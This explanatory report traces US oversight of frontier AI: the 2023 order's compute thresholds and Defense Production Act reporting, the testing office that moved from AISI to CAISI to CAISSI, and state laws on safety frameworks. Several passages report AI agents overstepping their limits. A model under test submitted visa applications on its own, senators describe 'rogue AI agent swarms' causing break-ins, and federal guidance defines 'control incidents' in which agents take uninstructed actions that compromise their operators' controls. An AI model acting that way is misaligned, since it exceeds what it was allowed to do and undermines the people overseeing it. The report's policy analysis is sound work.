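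A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Clusters do not sustain their theoretical maximum in practice, and one that averaged 40% of it would take about 29 days. The government was therefore asking for the location of any cluster that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

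A rule of thumb shows which models crossed the line:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. To make a prediction, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to correct the prediction takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. In its 2024 draft, the Commerce Department also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

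| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Larger general model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Biology model | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Yes |

The first model used 38% of the computation needed to reach the general threshold. Its developer could have trained it on more than twice as much text, up to about 41 trillion tokens, before having to report it. The biology model used less than a three-hundredth of the first model's computation but had to be reported because of its subject.

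The calculation assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. A trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active per token would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, far below the reporting threshold.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

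President Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act to require the reports. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to help the president secure the goods the military needed. Critics argued that Biden was stretching a supply law to cover product safety. They said the companies were selling mainly to civilians and chatbots were not in short supply. They also argued that if the country needed a standing system for overseeing AI, Congress should create it.

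The proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), defends the government's authority to collect test results under the Defense Production Act. Besides letting a president place orders with factories, the act authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." It specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense, which it defines to include homeland security. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already used this authority to survey other industries about matters such as their supply chains, finances and research.

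The bureau gave four reasons why the defense industry's needs justified questions about AI models:

- The government needed to know which models companies were building, so that it could decide whether to stimulate the development of others.
- Military equipment that relied on an unreliable model could cause accidents, so officials needed to see safety tests.
- An enemy might disable or manipulate a model, so they needed to know how companies protected it.
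- Foreign adversaries or terrorists might use a model to develop weapons, and the defense industry had to prepare for that.

The first three reasons concern the government as a buyer, and they fit the act well, because a military that plans to put a model in its equipment has an interest in how often the model fails. The fourth is closer to ordinary safety regulation. It covers models the military might never buy, and it explains why the bureau wanted to know about self-replication. The bureau tied this reason to supply as well, saying the information would show whether the defense industry needed more investment, but the connection is looser.

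The critics' argument is also stronger against indefinite quarterly reports than against a single survey, because a permanent reporting requirement looks more like regulation and less like a study. President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

The order's legal basis may help explain why it required companies to report test results but not to run tests. The act authorizes the government to obtain information, require reports and records, and inspect a company's books and property. This authority is a natural basis for demanding existing test results, but using it to make a company produce new ones would have been harder to defend.

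### The survey and the proposed rule of 2024

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported the start of the scheme in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

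The public has not seen the companies' answers to the survey. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. Companies probably reported more plans than test results. In September 2024, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and wrote that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use." A company still planning a model of that size could describe the training and the security around it, but had no finished model to test.

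On September 11, 2024, the bureau proposed to replace the one-time survey with quarterly reports. Companies would notify it by the middle of January, April, July and October of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send each company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau could require the company to correct an incomplete answer within 14 days and to clarify an answer within seven. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

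The questions would cover the three subjects listed in the order, as well as other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. This addition would have let officials ask about dangers nobody had foreseen in 2023. The bureau also redefined reportable clusters, raising the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data center. It planned a separate survey for biology models.

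The reporting burden looked small. The bureau estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time.

The draft's schedule was better suited to revealing plans than to delivering test results before a release, because none of its deadlines depended on a model's release date. Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, might notify the bureau of its model Larch on July 15 and answer the questions by mid-August. If it finished testing on August 20 and started selling Larch on September 1, its next notification would not be due until October 15, and its answers to the next set of questions might arrive in mid-November. By then, hospitals would have been exposed to Larch's hacking ability for more than ten weeks.

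The bureau took comments until October 11 and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive." A collection of AI companies' training plans and known weaknesses would be valuable to spies, so the government would have to protect it at least as well as the companies did.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the thresholds in Omaar (2024), *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The general objection to counting operations is that the amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its danger. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one and reproduce much of its skill at a fraction of the cost. A fixed threshold therefore misses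 a growing number of capable models each year, while also catching large models that are harmless.

Supporters can answer that the threshold only determined which developers had to report. The developer of a harmless model above it would have to do some paperwork, which is much less of a burden than a delayed launch. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because the government would not be told about it. The order partly addressed this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the reporting conditions regularly.

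The draft also left some doubt about which computation counted toward the threshold. The order's threshold applied to all the computation used to train a model, while the draft's applied to the computation in a "training run." Suppose a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model initially and 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it. The total would exceed the threshold, but if the two stages were separate runs, neither would exceed it alone. The draft defined training to include later refinement but did not explain when one run ended and another began.

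### What remained after January 20, 2025

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, as the Congressional Research Service notes. This removed the instruction to collect the reports. The bureau had not finalized its rule, so no regulation kept the reporting requirement in force. The scheme ended just under a year after the first survey, before quarterly reporting had begun.

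The Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the draft rule at the "Final Rule Stage" months after the revocation (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025). The entry may have been a leftover, since agencies can carry old entries forward. There is no sign that the department has since finalized or withdrawn the rule. The Defense Production Act still authorizes industry surveys, so a later administration could send AI companies another one without a new AI law.

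As of early December 2026, no federal law or regulation specifically requires companies to report their training plans or red-teaming results for frontier models. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and its detailed terms were still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions...*

The administration has, however, told companies to report incidents. In early October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Jay Clayton chairs, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Within days, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. Officials had processed none of them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the force's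 first "action."

The Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that the force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted a warning to the labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

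A company that wants the administration's goodwill has good reason to comply, but a task force's statement does not by itself create a legal duty. The demand is also for incident reports, which describe what a model has already done, while the 2023 order covered what companies planned to build and what their tests had found. Anthropic's model submitted its first visa application in May, and the State Department heard about it in October.

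Some state laws already require incident reports, and recent proposals would restore a federal duty to report on the models themselves. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on June 25, that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). The 2023 order did not specifically require companies to report such use, which cannot be inferred from the amount of computation used to train a model.

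## A government tester without powers, from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, companies no longer had to report test results to the government, but the government's testing office kept working. The office began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became CAISI in June 2025. Under both names, it has relied on agreements with developers to test their unreleased models. It had no legal powers before the revocation, and it still cannot make a company hand over a model, fix it or delay its release.

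Supporters think the office learns more without powers. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company whose model Larch can break into hospital computers, is deciding how much to show a government tester. If the tester could block the sale, Alder's lawyers would want to approve every answer, and its engineers would volunteer little. If the tester can only give advice, Alder risks less by handing over a version of Larch without safeguards and asking for help before the launch.

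Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, told the White House that CAISI's experts had become a "trusted resource" for leading AI developers (Budd, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supports CAISI as a place to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. Such support may reflect trust, but a company might also prefer CAISI to a regulator because CAISI cannot stop a release.

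The second argument for a government tester, with or without powers, is that the government has secret knowledge that companies lack. Alder's staff can ask Larch how to build a nuclear weapon, but they may not know whether its answer would work. A government weapons scientist would know, but could not lawfully tell them why. A tester with the right clearances can judge the answer in a classified setting and tell Alder to strengthen a safeguard without revealing which part of the answer was dangerous.

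### When the tester needs permission

CAISI can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer gives it access, because the model is on the developer's computers. The developer can refuse, supply an early version, or allow three days for a test that needs three weeks. A tester that wants to be given access again also has a reason to be lenient. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The highway agency can buy a car from a dealer.

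Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a company that refused CAISI's testing while its rivals cooperated might have to explain itself to customers, Congress and the federal agencies that buy its products. There is some support for this, since two developers had announced testing agreements with the office in 2024 and five had by May 2026. But neither announcement included Meta, which had signed the White House pledge of 2023 and would sign the one of September 2026. The pressure also works best if CAISI can publicly name the companies that refuse, and since June 2026 the White House has restricted what CAISI publishes.

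The argument about trust is also weakened by CAISI's place in government, because CAISI is not a regulator but belongs to the same department as one. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the new name, said that CAISI would regularly work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A year later, the department required Anthropic to get an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, though Transformer found little sign that the tests influenced the decision. Still, a company that gives CAISI an unprotected model cannot be sure that the results will stay away from officials with legal powers.

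### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on November 1, 2023, during a visit to Britain for its AI Safety Summit. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days earlier. The order's text does not mention an institute, so revoking the order took away some of the institute's work but did not abolish it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says only that the institute was established "following" the order, though some accounts, such as SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024), say that Biden set it up through the order.

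The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST, which has more than 120 years' experience in measurement. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. According to EA Crux Project's reference page *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute had an initial budget of $10 million, and by December 2024 more than 280 members had joined its consortium of companies and outside experts, which helped it develop guidelines.

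On August 29, 2024, the institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would also study how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

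The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period or any duty for the companies to act on its suggestions, or say whether they would supply models with their safeguards removed. By the end of the year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested one new model from each company before release.

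On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that gave the institute more specific work. It became the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, both before and after release. Within 180 days, it was to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover four abilities:

- helping with cyberattacks
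- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carrying out malicious acts autonomously
- automating the development of other models with such abilities

The institute was to share its findings with the president's national security adviser, other agencies where appropriate, and the developer. The more secret work went to other agencies. The National Security Agency was to build up classified testing of hacking ability, and the Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was to cover nuclear and radiological risks. In the memorandum, the president directed the institute to "pursue" tests because a memorandum can require a government office to ask for a model but cannot make a private company agree.

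In November, the institute set up a group called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, to connect these agencies. The institute had the relationships with companies, but much of the expertise on weapons was elsewhere in government. The group's first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health.

The institute also wrote guidance for developers. Its main draft, NIST AI 800-1, dealt with deliberate misuse of powerful models. It advised developers to predict how people might misuse a planned model, protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, and make sure that risk was under control before deployment. It also advised them to watch for misuse after release and tell the public how they were managing the risk.

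The advice on deployment went further than the 2023 commitments, in which companies had promised to test their models but not to hold back one that did badly. But the guidance was voluntary, and it was still a draft when President Biden left office. The institute had published a first draft in July 2024 and invited comments. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, replied in SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). The institute issued a second draft in January 2025.

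### What survived the renaming of June 2025

Kelly left in February 2025. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had set no binding standards, and its tests and guidance were voluntary for companies.

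Most of Lutnick's instructions preserved what the institute had been doing. CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, a role much like the one in President Biden's memorandum. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, and work with the military and intelligence agencies on test methods.

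Lutnick redirected CAISI's work toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." His examples did not include the memorandum's concern with models that act maliciously on their own, though "such as" left room for it. He also gave CAISI two tasks that had more to do with international competition. It was to assess foreign AI systems, including any hidden weaknesses or foreign influence in them, and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

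The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, confirmed CAISI's testing role. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to examine adversaries' models for security weaknesses. It also asked for research on whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions, and urged agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. The plan also addressed how to respond when AI systems fail or come under attack. NIST held a workshop on that subject in May 2026 for more than 400 people and published the findings in November (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

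Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition.

Each view was partly right. CAISI kept testing American models before release and later gained access to more of them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the office continued its evaluations even though people had expected it to move from AI safety to acceleration. The change Carvao described is clearer in the office's public work, where competition with China became a major subject.

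| Subject | AISI, until June 2025 | CAISI, since June 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | New terms for both; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 | Kept, with companies added |
| Tests before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Kept |
| Dangers named | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, malicious autonomous acts | "Demonstrable" risks, with hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples | Changed |
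| Budget | $10 million at first | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Kept, with a loan added |
| Staff | A small technical team | Still small, with some departures | Mostly kept |
| Leadership | One director for a year | Two directors in 2026, neither of whom lasted beyond about three months | Changed |
| Guidance | How to manage the risk of misuse | Mostly how to measure and monitor AI systems; later, how to handle incidents | Changed |
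| Consortium | More than 280 members, working on safety | Six task groups on measurement, with a focus on innovation and adoption | Changed |
| International work | A network of AI safety institutes; joint tests with Britain | The network under a new name; joint work with Britain; opposition to foreign regulation | Kept, with a task added |
| Foreign models | Not a main task | Published assessments of Chinese models | Added |
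| The word "safety" | In the office's name | Absent from the name | Dropped |

The international network also dropped the word "safety" from its name. Its members, which include Britain, Japan and the European Union, now work as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to NIST. The network published a list of good practices and open questions under that name, and CAISI has continued to work with the British institute, which had itself replaced "Safety" with "Security." The new names seem to have mattered less for international cooperation than Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation. That instruction could bring CAISI into conflict with its partners in Europe, where the law regulates powerful models.

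The change in guidance affects companies more directly. NIST AI 800-1 offered advice on when a model was ready for release, while the next documents in the series are mainly about how to measure and monitor models. NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI opened for comment until March 31, 2026, covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge." NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of evaluation, and NIST AI 800-4 covers the monitoring of deployed systems.

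Better measurement helps everyone who relies on a test. If one company gives its model ten attempts at each task and another allows only one, nobody can fairly compare the scores. But a developer could follow CAISI's benchmark guidance perfectly and still release a model with an alarming score.

CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems that agencies are considering buying. These tests could influence companies even without regulatory power, because a company may improve a model to win a federal contract. The arrangement does little about models that the government never buys.

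### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the 2024 agreements, they allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with the companies. The announcement came a month after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview and a day after reports that the White House was considering an order on reviewing new models. Axios called it a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

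NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. According to MeriTalk, these were the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs," or memoranda of understanding. NIST did not announce the new terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company now gives the government more access or less. Transformer reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements, without giving a reason.

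NIST described some of how the testing worked. Developers frequently supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies gave regular feedback through TRAINS, which had continued after the change of administration. The agreements also supported classified testing, which expanded CAISI's role, since Lutnick's 2025 statement had assigned it to lead only unclassified evaluations. In a classified setting, testers can use questions and reference answers that would be too dangerous to send to a company's ordinary servers.

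If CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations began with the first agreements in August 2024, the office was averaging about two a month. That is a fair amount of work for a small team, but the total is a poor measure of how thoroughly it tested each model. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release, which companies' models they covered, or how often a developer changed a model as a result. The figure could include several rounds of tests on one model and assessments of models already on sale.

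### Less control over its own work

The companies were giving CAISI access, but the White House was limiting its independence. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the office, but he held the job for only four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, was director when CAISI announced the May agreements.

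On June 9, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the instruction reflected concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and sharing its results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

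There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model found a flaw in banking software could help a criminal repeat the attack, and a company may be more willing to supply an unprotected model if it knows the results will stay private. But published reports can leave out dangerous details, and they let researchers check the government's methods. Budd made the second point in his letter of June 26, arguing that open findings helped the whole field and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible."

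The halt was partial. The office's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test it and had no American company's secrets to protect. As of November 8, however, ABC News reported that the office had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing.

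This leaves the public with little evidence of what CAISI achieves for American models. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found fewer weaknesses or the companies kept its findings confidential.

Transformer also describes CAISI as having little influence over the government's largest decisions. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical abilities of Anthropic's model, and he held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. But the decision to impose export controls came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In Transformer's view, the underlying problem is that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

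A comparison with Britain suggests that a lack of legal powers is only part of the explanation. The British institute cannot regulate companies either, but according to Transformer it has more influence in its government and works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

The British institute also has much more money and more than three times CAISI's staff. ABC News puts CAISI's annual funding at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

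CAISI already has a strong technical team, which money cannot buy quickly. As of a July article in Transformer, its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. A larger budget would let the team test more models in more depth, but would not give it a say in what the White House does with the results.

### CAISI since August 2026

Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was still doing both jobs in early November.

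The office then changed its name again. On September 29, President Trump told technology executives that the government would be "officially renaming" artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts consider the new term "more aspirational than accurate." The office's assignment hardly changed. Its web page lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's 2025 statement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI."

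CAISI's recent guidance addresses loss of control, a danger missing from Lutnick's list of examples. In October it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, in publishing ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security. The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting down unwanted activity, keeping evidence, and strengthening containment before agents resume work.

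One of the ten practices is to notify the government. The document calls all ten voluntary, but earlier that month President Trump's Super Intelligence Force had said that companies must disclose security incidents involving their models. A company that followed the guidance would probably also meet that demand, but one that didn't want to report an incident could point out that the government itself calls reporting voluntary.

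In November the office published a draft on "uplift," which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. For example, testers might ask two similar groups of students to plan the same laboratory procedure and give only one group the model. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find may sound dangerous but add little risk. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

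The office's place in the government has become less clear. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the testing office more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the arrangement.

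The critics' concern also has support outside that report. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to Lutnick in October that the Commerce Department had removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August. He was mainly concerned about the census and economic statistics, but he also named NIST among the agencies whose data the public relies on. He did not allege that anyone had altered an AI evaluation, but the policy change would leave a CAISI scientist with less protection if someone tried to.

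### What a law would change

CAISI exists mainly because of decisions by presidents and commerce secretaries. Congress funds it but has not passed a law that establishes it or defines its work. Two administrations could therefore create it, rename it twice and change its priorities without a vote in Congress, and a future secretary could close it the same way.

Senator Cantwell and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsored a bill in 2024 to establish the AI Safety Institute by law. A Senate committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2026 Young introduced S. 3952 with Cantwell as a co-sponsor. The new bill would write CAISI into law and direct it to develop voluntary standards for AI testing, according to Roll Call.

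A similar draft from the House Science Committee (2026), dated June 16, would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days of the law's passage. Transformer reports that the committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act later that month and that the act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

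The House bill would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department. They see a possible conflict between the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth and the job of finding faults in one of the country's fastest-growing industries. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and nuclear expertise. But companies might be less open with a tester in a department that builds weapons than with one at NIST.

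Transformer argues that a law would help protect CAISI from political influence and help it attract staff. A law would also make the office harder to abolish, but one that merely established CAISI would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The White House could still have removed Burns, told the office to stop publishing, and made its decision about Anthropic without giving CAISI's tests much weight. To prevent that, Congress would need to add specific protections, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish a summary of each evaluation.

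Neither bill, as Roll Call and Transformer describe them, would make testing compulsory. Alder could still decline to show CAISI its model.

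## A legal duty to test in state laws and bills in Congress

CAISI tests only the models that companies choose to show it. Since 2024, several legislatures have considered testing mandates that would take away that choice. As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States requires a government test of a frontier model before release. California's SB 53, the only state law on frontier models already in force, requires developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but lets them choose which tests to run.

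### The case for compulsion

A company's managers can drop a promise to test whenever they change their minds, perhaps because of a new chief executive, a shortage of cash or a rival's launch, but a statute stays in force until legislators repeal it, usually after a public debate.

Competition makes voluntary promises to test harder to keep. Suppose a company needs three weeks to test a model for biological dangers while a rival is preparing to launch a similar one. If only the first company tests, it loses three weeks of sales and perhaps some large customers. Its managers may think the test is worthwhile and still skip it because they expect the rival to skip it too. A law that requires both companies to test delays each of them by the same three weeks.

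Outsiders also have trouble checking whether companies keep their promises, as Wang and colleagues found with the 2023 commitments. An official with legal powers could demand a company's test records and penalize it for a false answer.

In a September 2026 letter quoted by Solender, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the threat to the country's computer systems, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They were referring to recent break-ins that happened while companies were testing their own models, so industry-led evaluations had themselves caused harm.

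The main weakness of this case is that the tests are immature. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution*, which favors mandatory checks, concedes that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, expects it to take years to develop methods for measuring loss of control and to train certified assessors. A company could meet a mandate with a poor test and then advertise the result. Supporters can reply that a law doesn't have to name the tests, because it can require companies to cooperate with a tester and let an agency update the methods.

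### California's vetoed testing mandate

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, came closer to a testing mandate than any state law since. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some costly modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, guard against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely.

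Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Alder would therefore have had to complete its biological test. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

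Besides requiring testing, the bill forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers judged the risk themselves and did not need a license or other official approval, but the state attorney general could sue them if they judged badly. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to have a yearly outside audit.

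Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after many technology companies and investors opposed it. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

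### Three state laws built on published plans

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, replaced the ban on unreasonably risky releases with a duty to be open about risk. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Each of these large developers must publish a framework that explains how it decides which abilities are too dangerous, assesses its models for them and uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

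SB 53 does not require any specific test, but it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If Alder is large enough and its framework promises a biological test for every model, selling Larch without one would break the law. If the framework promises only a review by Alder's own experts, Alder could comply without that test. The law therefore makes a large developer's promises in its framework legally binding, which the 2023 commitments did not, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

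Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require an outside audit. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

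New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

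Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Because they are annual, they need not coincide with a release. A company that passed its audit in January could launch a new model in March, before its next audit.

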